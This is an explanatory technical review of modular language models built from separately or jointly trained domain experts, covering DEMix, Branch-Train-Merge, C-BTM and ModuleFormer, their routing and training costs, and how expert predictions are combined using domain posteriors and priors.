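# Modular language models built from separately trained domain experts

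## Language models, domains and experts

A modular language model is a text-predicting program whose parts, called experts, specialise in different kinds of material, such as court opinions, medical papers or computer code. Developers train most language models in one long run on a single large mixture of text, using every parameter (adjustable number in the network) throughout. For modular models, they usually train the experts on separate data and join them afterwards. In a related group of models, they train all the experts together, and the division of material among the experts develops during training. The work runs from DEMix in 2021 to BAR and EMO in the spring of 2026.

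Adding a new expert later mostly preserves what the model already does, if developers leave the existing parameters alone. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, the paper that introduced BAR, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a mathematics expert and added experts for code, tool use and safety one at a time. The mathematics score fell from 57.9 to 56.2. The general chat score fell further, from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the finished one.

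An expert trained separately on its own domain largely stays specialised when it works alongside others. Experts trained together on mixed text usually do not specialise by subject, though *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) presents a way to make groups of them do so. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds of expert comes from models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

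Separate experts make a model easier to update, since a developer with better code data can retrain only the code expert and the router. A hospital or bank whose records may not leave the building can train an expert on site and share only its weights. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation. If a licence expires or some of the text turns out to be harmful, deleting one expert is much easier than removing that text's influence from a model trained on all the data together.

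### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the fragment "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program samples one token from this distribution, adds it to the fragment and runs the model again.

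The network that computes these probabilities is nearly always a transformer, which passes each token through a stack of similar blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). The transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and each block adds to that vector in two steps.

The first step is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. For each token, attention computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, with larger weights on the more relevant ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention allows the vector for "it" to draw on the vector for "chicken". The second step is the feedforward layer, a small two-layer network:

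$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector of one token, the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer applies the same weights at every position and processes each token separately, which makes it a convenient place to put experts. A designer can use one feedforward layer for medical text and another for legal text without changing attention, the part that moves information between tokens. After the last block, an output layer turns each vector into next-token probabilities.

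### Training, fine-tuning and forgetting

Training compares the model's predictions with real text. At each position the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. A dense model uses all its weights on every input, so every batch of text can change all of them.

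Fine-tuning continues the same training on new data, for instance to make a general model better at law or medicine. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Fine-tuning a dense model can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities, because it changes the weights that hold them. Shi and colleagues, for example, continued training a general model with 7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of code. Its average on four coding tests rose from 1.1 to 21.0, while its average on nine general multiple-choice tests fell from 68.7 to 40.5. Changing fewer weights doesn't fully prevent forgetting. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, found it even with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Training on the old and new data together works well, but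 the developer needs to have kept the old data and must spend compute processing it again.

### Perplexity

Many of the experiments measure a model by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text it did not see in training. If the model gives a text of $n$ tokens an overall probability $P$, the perplexity is $P^{-1/n}$.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probability of the whole text is their product, 1/64. The inverse of that is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The loss gives the same number, because the average of $-\log p$ over the three tokens is $\log 4$, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

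The perplexities of two models are directly comparable only if the models use the same tokeniser and are tested on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the figure depends on how a model splits text into tokens. The choice of text matters at least as much. In *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), the same dense model had a perplexity of 6.8 on court opinions and 28.4 on Reddit comments. A legal expert with a perplexity of 7 is therefore not necessarily better than a Reddit expert with a perplexity of 28, because court opinions are easier to predict.

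### Domains, experts and routers

Researchers define a domain as a kind of text or a target capability. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that what a domain is "remains a matter of debate" and define domains by the source of the text. Their eight training domains include court opinions, medical papers, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments. Large web collections often lack source labels, so *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) clusters documents automatically by the words in them. Morrison and colleagues use "domain" to mean a capability, such as mathematics or safety, which they define by choosing a dataset that teaches it.

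Results for one sort of domain may not carry over to another. Court opinions can be identified from a few sentences by their vocabulary, whereas safety, in the sense of refusing harmful requests, has to apply whatever the subject of the conversation. Domains overlap even when they are defined by source. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues used their finished model to estimate where Reddit comments came from, and the estimate was about 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news.

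An expert is a model, or part of one, trained on one domain. When a model's experts are trained jointly, the word just means one of several parallel sub-networks, none of which has an assigned domain.

A router determines which experts process an input and how much weight each one gets. It can be a simple rule, as in DEMix training, where the expert for a document's labelled domain gets weight 1 and the others get 0. It can also be a small trained network, like the single linear layer that BAR places in each transformer block. A learned router can also cause forgetting. Shen and colleagues point out that it may wrongly send old-domain text to a new expert even when the old experts are frozen and intact.

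### The standard mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, or MoE, several parallel feedforward networks take the place of the single feedforward layer in a transformer block. For each token the router gives every expert a weight, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its router weight. Suppose four experts get weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. The output is 0.5 times that of the first expert plus 0.3 times that of the second, and the other two experts are not run. Some designs rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The chosen pair may differ from one token to the next and, for the same token, from one block to the next.

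This arrangement saves computation, because most of the model is idle for any one token, but it does not save memory. The standard mixture that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with 8 of 128 experts active in each layer. All 14 billion still have to be loaded, since the next token may use any of them.

A router tends to pick the same few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. A common one is $n\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average router probability. With 100 experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if the router spreads tokens evenly and close to 100 if it sends them all to one expert. The formula doesn't take subject matter into account, so an even split by punctuation gives as low a penalty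 as an even split by topic.

### Fully separate, partly shared or trained together

Three quite different designs use this vocabulary, and it is easy to confuse them.

In some systems, such as *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) and the clustering-based C-BTM (2023), each expert is a complete language model that shares no parameters with the others. The experts are combined only by averaging their predictions or their weights. Deleting an expert removes everything that it alone learned. But each expert begins as a copy of the same partly trained seed model, so Li and colleagues guarantee that deleting an expert removes its domain only if the seed model never trained on that domain.

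DEMix, FlexOlmo and BAR instead use one set of attention layers for all domains and a separate set of feedforward networks for each. How much of a domain's influence is removed by deleting its expert depends on how the shared layers were trained. DEMix trains them on all eight domains, and Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues say that removing an expert does not guarantee that its content is gone. FlexOlmo freezes the shared layers after training them on public data, so private text affects only its owner's expert. BAR lets some shared layers change while each expert trains and then averages the resulting versions, so those layers are probably still influenced by every expert's data.

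In the remaining design, the experts are trained together in one run on mixed text, and nobody assigns them a domain. The standard mixture of experts, ModuleFormer and EMO all work this way. ModuleFormer belongs here because its original experts learned jointly from unlabelled text and any specialisation had to emerge from the training objective, although it has much the same aims as DEMix and also lets developers add new experts later and freeze the old ones. EMO also uses no labels, but it restricts all tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts.

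Confusing these designs leads to wrong conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that a standard mixture, whose experts are trained jointly, groups tokens by features such as prepositions and definite articles. That is not evidence that a legal expert fails to specialize in law when it has trained only on court opinions since being copied from the seed model.

### What it means for specialisation to survive

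The claim that experts "stay specialised" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

Specialization can mean that an expert is best on its own domain. To test this, researchers run every expert on unseen text from every domain and compare perplexities on the same text. Each of the eight DEMix experts has lower perplexity on its home domain than the other seven. This test uses experts one at a time, so it doesn't measure what happens when several contribute to the same prediction.

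It can also mean that the combined model keeps the expert's score. Retained performance is the combined model's score as a share of the expert's own score on the same tasks. BAR's code expert scored 50.4 alone and the combined model scored 49.9, so it retained 99%. Good experts do not ensure a good combined model. Morrison and colleagues trained independent dense models for the same domains, and these scored 62.1 on mathematics when joined by a router but 0.3 when their weights were averaged.

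Finally, it can mean that the output depends on that expert. A combined model could still score well in medicine without its medical expert if its shared layers or a neighbouring expert had learned enough medicine, so researchers test for dependence by switching the expert off. In a small DEMix model, this raised perplexity on the missing expert's domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of models never trained on the domain. Removing an expert should also harm mainly its own domain. When Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert, news writing got worse while other tasks barely changed. The reverse test keeps only the experts that seem relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard mixture lost about 10 percentage points on subject tests and EMO lost about 1. For any one subject, the standard mixture depends on too many experts for a small group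 to replace the full set.

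## How the experts are trained

Recent designs such as FlexOlmo and BAR draw on four training procedures from 2021 to 2023: DEMix, Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), its clustering-based variant C-BTM, and ModuleFormer.

### DEMix: a feedforward network for each domain

A DEMix model is a transformer in which every block has eight parallel feedforward networks of the same size, one per training domain, instead of a single feedforward layer. All eight domains share the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues train the whole network in one run, starting from random weights.

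During training, the router follows each document's source label. In each block, every token of a court opinion passes through the shared attention and then the legal feedforward network, so the gradient from that document changes only the shared weights and the legal experts. The researchers give all eight experts the same amount of text, so training needs no balancing penalty. But the corpus is uneven, with 25 billion words of Reddit comments and only 0.7 billion words of newswire sentences, so the smaller domains run out of fresh text sooner.

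The extra feedforward networks enlarge a model from 125 million parameters to 512 million, and another from 1.3 billion to 7 billion. The growth is less than eightfold because each model still has only one set of attention layers and embeddings. The amount of arithmetic per update stays the same, since each token still passes through one feedforward network per block.

This layout also reduces the time that GPUs spend waiting for each other. In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the whole model and processes a different batch. The GPUs average their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical, so they all wait for the slowest. DEMix assigns each GPU to a single domain. With 128 GPUs, 16 process legal text, and only those 16 average their gradients for the legal experts. For $n$ GPUs, the expert layers need eight synchronisations over $n/8$ GPUs instead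 of one over all $n$. The shared layers still synchronise across every GPU, and the total amount of data that the GPUs exchange does not fall.

In practice the saving was modest. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues measured 55 trillion operations per second on each GPU for DEMix at the largest size, against 51 trillion for a dense model, and found no difference at the two smallest sizes. When Li and colleagues later timed both, DEMix completed 11% more updates per second than the dense model at 350 million parameters but 3% fewer at 1.3 billion.

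Earlier mixtures of experts usually alternated expert layers with shared ones. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs of DEMix and got worse perplexity on the training domains, especially those whose vocabulary overlaps least with the rest. They suspect that a shared feedforward layer is a bottleneck because its features have to suit text as different as court opinions and product reviews, but they did not test this explanation further. If it is correct, the attention layers might also be a bottleneck, since DEMix shares them across domains.

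Unlike DEMix experts, BTM experts share no layers. Li and colleagues compared the two designs on the same eight domains with the same number of updates. At the largest size, average perplexity was 13.7 for DEMix and 13.0 for BTM. They attribute BTM's lower perplexity to the complete separation of its experts, but the BTM model also had about 50% more parameters in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing layers.

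DEMix trains its shared layers on all eight domains in the same run, so all the data has to be available at once. A hospital, for example, could not train the original medical expert on its own premises and contribute it afterwards.

### Branch-Train-Merge: a complete model for each domain

BTM removes this requirement after an initial phase of shared training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Seed: train one model on a varied mixture of text for part of the compute budget.
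2. Branch: make one copy of the seed model for each domain.
3. Train: continue training each copy on its own domain, with the usual next-token loss.
4. Merge: add the finished copies to the set of experts.

The last step, merging, adds models to the set without changing any weights, so its name is a little misleading. The experts interact only when someone combines them for use.

A developer can repeat the branch, train and merge steps whenever new domains arrive. By then there are several experts to copy from, so a new one starts from a weighted average of their parameters:

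$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights of expert $i$, and $w_i$ is the domain posterior, the estimated probability that the new text belongs to that expert's domain. If a sample of COVID-19 papers had a posterior of 0.7 for medicine and 0.3 for news, the new expert would start at 0.7 times the medical expert's weights plus 0.3 times the news expert's. Li and colleagues also tried starting from the closest expert alone, but the weighted average worked better. The training that follows neither uses nor changes the existing experts.

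Li and colleagues used this loop to build a set of 64 experts in four batches. The first batch was the eight DEMix domains, with 75% of its compute going to the seed model. Experts in the second and third batches started from weighted averages of all earlier experts and trained for 40 GPU-hours each, and those in the last batch trained for 20. Training the whole set took 2,565 GPU-hours. The researchers hoped later experts would need less training because they inherit more, but they did not compare schedules and call the right budget for each stage an open question.

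Once the copies separate, they exchange no gradients. At 1.3 billion parameters per expert, this allowed 33% more updates per second than dense training on the same hardware, but at 125 million the gain was only 5%. Separate training is also easier to schedule. Dense training at the largest size used 128 GPUs at once, whereas each expert needed at most 16, and the experts could train at different times or one after another on the same machines. The seed phase still required 128 GPUs.

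### How much shared training the experts need

The seed phase is the only part of BTM that needs central coordination, so keeping it short would be useful. Li and colleagues held total compute fixed and varied the share used for the seed model. When they averaged the experts' predictions, results changed little between shares of 20% and 80% and were best at about 40% to 60%. A 10% share still gave clearly better results than no seed training.

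A longer seed phase worked better for unfamiliar text. The best share of the training budget to spend on it was roughly 20% to 50% for the eight training domains, and 50% to 80% for eight other domains that had no expert of their own. At the largest model size, skipping the seed phase also did more harm on those other domains. Experts that started from random weights reached a perplexity of 13.3 on the training domains and 17.8 on the others, compared with 13.0 and 16.3 for experts that spent half the budget on the seed phase.

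Averaging the experts' weights depends much more on the seed phase. Without one, it gave perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that weight averaging works only when models have shared part of their training. A network can store the same feature in many different places, so a given weight may serve unrelated purposes in two models trained separately, and averaging its two values then gives one that works in neither model. Some shared training seems to make the models' layouts similar enough to prevent this. Averaging worked best when the seed phase took about 60% to 70% of the compute, though a fairly wide range around that gave similar results.

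The choice of text for the seed phase matters less than one might expect. In experiments with 125 million parameters per expert, Li and colleagues trained the seed on five different corpora and then specialised the copies on the usual eight domains:

| Text used for the seed model | Average perplexity on the eight training domains | Average perplexity on eight other domains |
|---|---|---|
| The eight training domains | 17.2 | 22.7 |
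| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 23.2 |
| C4, a general web collection | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| StackOverflow | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 24.9 |

Cleanly deleting a domain later requires a seed model that never trained on that domain. Judging by the table, training the seed on Wikipedia or general web text raises perplexity by only about half a point to a point.

More recent experiments on small models also suggest that the seed does not need much training before it is copied. Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, used Pythia, an open family of models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. He fine-tuned separate copies of one checkpoint on code, science and fiction, then joined them with a small trained router. With 410-million-parameter models, the joined system's loss was 7.0% to 8.8% lower than the best single expert's, whether the shared checkpoint came 3.5% of the way through the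 original training run or at the end. Plain averaging of the experts' weights did 3.4% worse than the best single expert.

The evidence that experts must start from a common checkpoint is much stronger for systems that average weights than for those that combine predictions. Kumaresan describes a common checkpoint as a necessary condition, which seems too strong for systems that combine predictions. In his own tests, using experts from mismatched checkpoints made the routing less clear-cut but apparently reduced performance only modestly. Li and colleagues also built a working ensemble with no seed training.

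Neither set of experiments shows how the best seed phase changes with the size of the budget, which is what Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, set out to measure. Suppose the seed trains on $S$ tokens and each of $K$ experts then trains on $B$ tokens, so that the total is $S + KB$. A token of shared training helps every domain a little, while a token of specialised training helps only one. Splitting starts to pay when the benefit to that one domain exceeds the small benefits to all $K$ domains added together. If $L(S,B)$ is the loss summed over all domains, the break-even point for a model that has not yet split is where

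$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = K\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial S}$$

The factor of $K$ appears because raising $B$ by one token means training on $K$ more tokens, one for each expert. With a large total budget, continuing shared training for some time beyond this point works better.

Seto and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to several hundred training runs on web text divided into 16 clusters. It predicts that as the budget grows, the best seed phase gets longer in tokens but becomes a smaller share of the total. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the predicted best seed phase is 340 billion tokens of shared training, or 47% of the budget. That share is in the middle of the range Li and colleagues found, but the budgets are too different for the agreement to mean much.

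Short seed phases worked less well here than in the earlier work. With 1.3 billion parameters and budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens, experts with no shared training were much worse than a single model trained on everything, and they needed about 40 billion shared tokens to match it. One likely reason is that Seto and colleagues send each document to just one expert, whereas Li and colleagues average the predictions of several, so one expert can make up for another's errors. Model size also matters. Models with 125 million parameters, which had far more text relative to their size, did well with no shared phase.

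Seto and colleagues also showed in a small experiment why specialising helps. They trained a tiny transformer to memorise two phone books of 80,000 made-up entries each. When the books had no entries in common and training time was limited, accuracy peaked with 20% to 40% of the training shared. It then fell towards zero as the shared part grew, because one model could not memorise both books. When the two books were identical, more shared training was always better. Real domains lie between these extremes, so the best length for the seed phase presumably depends on how much they overlap.

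### C-BTM: finding the domains by clustering

C-BTM adds a clustering step before the branch step, so it does not need the source labels that DEMix and BTM rely on. Clustering also lets a developer choose the number of domains, whereas eight labelled sources are hard to split into 16 or 32 domains.

Gururangan, Li and colleagues first convert each document into a tf-idf vector, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. An entry is large if the word is frequent in that document but rare in the collection. They drop very common words, replace all numbers with a single placeholder and compress each vector to 100 dimensions. Documents with similar vocabulary have vectors that are close together.

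The clustering method is a variant of k-means. Ordinary k-means starts with $K$ cluster centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents and repeats. On web text this tends to produce a few huge clusters and a long tail of tiny ones, which would leave some experts with hardly any data. The balanced version adds the condition that all clusters must be the same size. For $N$ documents with vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and centres $h_1, \dots, h_K$, it chooses a cluster $a_n$ for each document so as to solve

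$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}(h_{a_n}, w_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_n = k] = \frac{N}{K} \ \text{ for every } k$$

Balanced k-means minimises the total distance between documents and their cluster centres while giving every cluster exactly $N/K$ documents. Suppose there are four documents and two centres, A and B. Documents 1 and 2 are each at distance 1 from A and 5 from B, document 3 is at distance 2 from A and 3 from B, and document 4 is at distance 5 from A and 1 from B. Ordinary k-means would assign the first three documents to A and the fourth to B. Balanced k-means must assign two to each, so it moves document 3 to B, which adds 1 to the total distance, whereas moving document 1 or 2 would add 4.

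The algorithm enforces equal cluster sizes only while it finds the centres, and a sample of a few hundred thousand documents is enough for that step. It then assigns every document in the full collection to its nearest centre, so the final clusters are only roughly equal in size. Gururangan, Li and colleagues found that balancing made little difference with eight clusters, but that the unbalanced version was consistently worse with 32.

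Many of the resulting clusters correspond to recognisable subjects. In a collection of academic papers, one cluster has "stars" and "galaxies" among its most typical words and another has "students" and "education". The 32 clusters in web text include sport, cooking and home interiors, but also one with the typical words "site", "page" and "website", and another with "just", "like" and "know". These last two reflect the type of page or the tone of the writing more than any subject, so a domain in C-BTM can be quite different from a domain in BTM.

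After clustering, training follows the BTM steps, except that Gururangan, Li and colleagues used existing seed models instead of training their own. These were the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter versions of OPT, an openly available family of language models. Each of the $K$ experts then trains on about $1/K$ of the text using $1/K$ of the GPUs, so the total computation is the same as for continuing to train a single OPT model on all the text. With 128 clusters and 168 billion tokens, no expert needed more than 8 GPUs.

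Because the number of clusters is now a free choice, the researchers tested values from 1 to 128 to find the best one. The best number grew with the amount of training text. At 168 billion tokens, their largest budget, 16 clusters gave the lowest perplexity on both web text and academic papers. With more clusters, each expert gets too little text. At that budget, 16 experts have about 10.5 billion tokens each, while 128 have only 1.3 billion. Using more clusters than the best number did not hurt performance much, though, and at the largest budget even 128 clusters did better than one.

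Seto and colleagues also settled on 16 clusters for models of 1.3 billion parameters, using a different web collection and a different kind of document vector. Their results don't clearly favor that number, however. Four clusters did best when the shared seed phase was short, and with a longer seed phase, 16 clusters caught up with four but did not clearly overtake them. The best number probably depends on the length of the seed phase and the variety of the text, as well as the amount of data.

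The groups need to be meaningful. When Gururangan, Li and colleagues assigned documents to clusters at random, the combined experts did worse than a single model, by a margin that grew with the number of clusters. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiments with BTM, eight experts trained on random portions of the text had an average perplexity of 17.4 at the largest size, against 13.0 for eight domain experts with the same seed phase and budget. Combining several models therefore doesn't by itself explain the gains from either method.

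Clusters and source labels seem to be about equally good as a basis for this specialisation, even though they divide text differently. In the academic collection, most papers labelled as political science or environmental science fell into a single cluster, while computer science and physics were spread over several. Gururangan, Li and colleagues compared the two methods on eight sources from the Pile, a large public text collection. Eight experts based on clusters reached a perplexity of 8.3, eight based on source labels reached 8.4, and a single model reached 8.5. These runs used only 5.2 billion tokens, and a difference of 0.1 is too small to show that clustering is better, but the results suggest that a developer without labels loses little by using clusters. Labels have the advantage that people can understand them, which matters if a contract or court order requires removing a particular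 source.

### ModuleFormer: experts that train together

Shen and colleagues train all of ModuleFormer's experts from random weights in a single run on the Pile, without using labels or clusters. A learned router chooses among the experts separately for each token.

The design extends the standard mixture of experts to attention. Each block in the smaller models has 32 feedforward experts and 16 attention experts, and the router activates the top two or four of each kind for every token. The smallest model has 4 billion parameters and uses about 350 million per token. The attention experts within a block share key and value weights, but each has its own query and output weights.

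Attention itself also works differently. In a standard transformer, all earlier tokens compete at once for a share of the attention. ModuleFormer uses a "stick-breaking" rule, which starts at the current token and works backwards. If $b_i$ is the probability that token $i$ matches what the current token $t$ is looking for, the attention weight of token $i$ is

$$a_i = b_i\,(1-b_{i+1})(1-b_{i+2})\cdots(1-b_t)$$

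Suppose the three most recent tokens, starting with the latest, have match probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The latest gets a weight of 0.1. The next gets 0.5 of the remaining 0.9, which is 0.45, and the third gets 0.8 of the remaining 0.45, which is 0.36. Because recent matches take priority, the model needs no separate signal for word order. This change is not directly related to modularity, but it had a large effect. In a test with 100 billion training tokens, returning to a standard form of attention raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 19.9.

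The part that is meant to produce specialisation is the mutual-information loss, which Shen and colleagues add to the usual next-token loss. Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another, in this case about which expert is in use by observing the token. Training minimises its negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(m \mid x)$$

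Here $m$ is the choice of expert and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of tokens in the batch. $H$ is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one expert and highest when it is spread evenly over all of them.

The term $H(m)$ is the entropy of expert use over the whole batch. Averaging the router's probabilities over all tokens gives each expert's overall share $p(m)$, and the entropy is then $-\sum_m p(m)\log p(m)$. Because the loss subtracts $H(m)$, training favors high entropy and pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

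The term $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy of the router's probabilities $g(m \mid x)$ for a single token, $-\sum_m g(m \mid x)\log g(m \mid x)$. It has a positive sign in the loss, so training pushes the router to concentrate each token's weight on a few experts.

A case with four experts shows why the loss needs both terms:

| What the router does | $H(m)$ | Average $H(m \mid x)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
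| Every token spreads its weight evenly over all four experts | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every token puts all its weight on the same expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each token puts all its weight on one expert, and the four experts get equal numbers of tokens | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |

Only the last arrangement lowers the loss. The common balancing penalty, $n\sum_i f_i P_i$, equals 1 in both the first and last rows, so it does not distinguish an undecided router from one that sends different tokens to different experts.

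But like that penalty, the mutual-information loss has no term for subject matter, so the experts will divide by domain only if doing so also helps the model predict text.

The new loss worked about as well as an existing one for training a general model. Shen and colleagues compared it with the balancing loss from ST-MoE, an earlier mixture of experts, again using 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.5 with the mutual-information loss, 18.2 with the ST-MoE loss and 19.4 with no balancing. On five multiple-choice tests, the mutual-information loss was slightly ahead of ST-MoE on two and slightly behind on three.

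Training the experts together also requires the coordination that BTM largely removed. Training the smallest ModuleFormer took 48 GPUs six days in one synchronised run. In many mixtures of experts, the GPUs also have to send tokens to each other at every expert layer, because the chosen expert may be on another machine. Gururangan, Li and colleagues trained a mixture of this kind to compare with C-BTM, and it became much slower as they added GPUs.

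The table below compares the four procedures.

| Procedure | What the experts share | Who or what assigns the domain | Do the experts communicate during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Attention layers and embeddings | The document's source label | Yes, the shared layers synchronise at every update |
| BTM | Starting weights from a seed model or earlier experts | The document's source label | No, not after the seed phase |
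| C-BTM | Starting weights from an existing model | Balanced k-means on tf-idf vectors | No |
| ModuleFormer | Embeddings, routers and some attention weights | Nobody; a learned router picks experts for each token | Yes, all experts train in one synchronised run |

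## How the experts are combined and what running them costs

During training, a source label or a cluster assignment determines which expert gets each document. A user's question to the finished model usually comes with neither, and it may combine two domains or fit none of them. DEMix, BTM and C-BTM therefore estimate from the text itself how much weight to give each expert.

### Weighting experts by how well they predict the text

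Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues worked out a weighting rule for DEMix, and Li and colleagues reused it for BTM. The rule treats the domain of the current text as an unknown, $D$, with one possible value for each of the $n$ experts. To get the probability of the next token, it takes the token's probability under each domain, multiplies it by the probability of that domain and adds up the results:

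$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)$ is expert $j$'s prediction. The domain posterior $p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$ is that expert's weight. The result is an output ensemble, a weighted average of the experts' next-token probabilities.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

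$$p(D=j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t} \mid D=j)\; p(D=j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_{<t} \mid D=i)\; p(D=i)}$$

The prior, $p(D=j)$, is the probability of domain $j$ before the model has processed any of the text. The likelihood, $p(x_{<t} \mid D=j)$, is the probability that expert $j$ gives to the whole text so far, which is the product of its probabilities for each token. An expert that has predicted the text well therefore gets more weight in predicting the next token. The rule needs no extra network or training, and if all the experts are running anyway, the likelihoods can be calculated from the probabilities they already produce.

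Suppose a legal and a medical expert have equal priors, and the text so far has a log-likelihood of −100 under the legal expert and −103 under the medical one. The text is then $e^3$, or about 20.1, times as likely under the legal expert, so the legal expert's weight is 20.1/21.1 = 0.953 and the medical expert's is 0.047. If the legal expert gives the next token a probability of 0.30 and the medical expert gives it 0.02, the ensemble's probability is 0.953 × 0.30 + 0.047 × 0.02 = 0.287.

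On long texts the weights become very uneven, because log-likelihoods add up over tokens. If the text in the example is 30 tokens long, the legal expert is ahead by 0.1 per token, which means its perplexity is about 10% lower. With the same lead per token over 300 tokens, the total gap is 30 and the odds in its favour are about 10 trillion to 1. The other expert then has almost no influence, even though its predictions are only slightly worse.

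This also makes the weights slow to adjust when the subject changes. If computer code follows the 300 tokens of law, a code expert has to close the gap of 30 before it gets equal weight. With an advantage of 0.5 per token on code, that takes 60 tokens. The DEMix and BTM experiments processed text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, which limits how large such a gap can get.

BTM experts share no layers, so a program can combine only their final probabilities. DEMix experts sit inside one network, so their outputs can be mixed earlier. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues derive their mixing rule for next-token probabilities, but their illustration shows the weights mixing feedforward outputs inside a block.

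### Choosing the prior

The prior matters most near the start of a text, when there is little evidence to separate the experts. If two experts' log-likelihoods differ by only 0.3, equal priors give them weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the better expert instead has a prior of 0.9, its weight is 0.92.

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tested three priors. The uniform prior gives every domain the same probability. The updating prior is a running average of the posteriors at the end of earlier blocks of test text:

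$$p(D_t=j) \propto \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lambda^{\,t-t'}\; p(D_{t'}=j \mid x_{t'})$$

The decay factor $\lambda$ reduces the influence of older blocks, whose estimates tend to be noisier. The researchers tried four values and found that 0.3 usually worked well. At that value, the most recent block supplies about 70% of the prior and the one before it about 21%.

The researchers estimate the cached prior from a separate sample of the kind of text the model will be tested on. They compute the posterior on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens and keep the result fixed as the prior. The estimates usually settled after about 50 sequences, so 100 was a cautious choice.

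The table below gives average perplexity on eight domains that had no expert of their own. The column headings are the sizes of the equivalent dense models.

| How DEMix combines its experts | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best single expert for each domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal weights for all experts | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Posterior with uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
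| Posterior with updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Posterior with cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

The cached prior did best, but Li and colleagues list the sample it requires among the limitations of BTM. A hospital could easily collect 100 sequences of its own records, but the operator of a general chatbot doesn't know what the next user will ask.

The updating prior needs no such sample and did almost as well. However, it relies on neighbouring documents being similar, as they are when researchers test one domain at a time. It would probably help much less in a service that gets a legal question from one user and a recipe request from the next.

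Mixing experts also helps when the domain is known. On the eight training domains, the largest DEMix model had an average perplexity of 13.8 when it used only the expert for the labelled domain, and 13.4 when it combined experts using a cached prior. Perplexity fell most on Reddit comments, from 30.6 to 28.1, and stayed at 6.7 on court opinions. A Reddit comment can be about medicine, news or almost anything else, so it makes sense that other experts can help.

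### Weights from cluster centres

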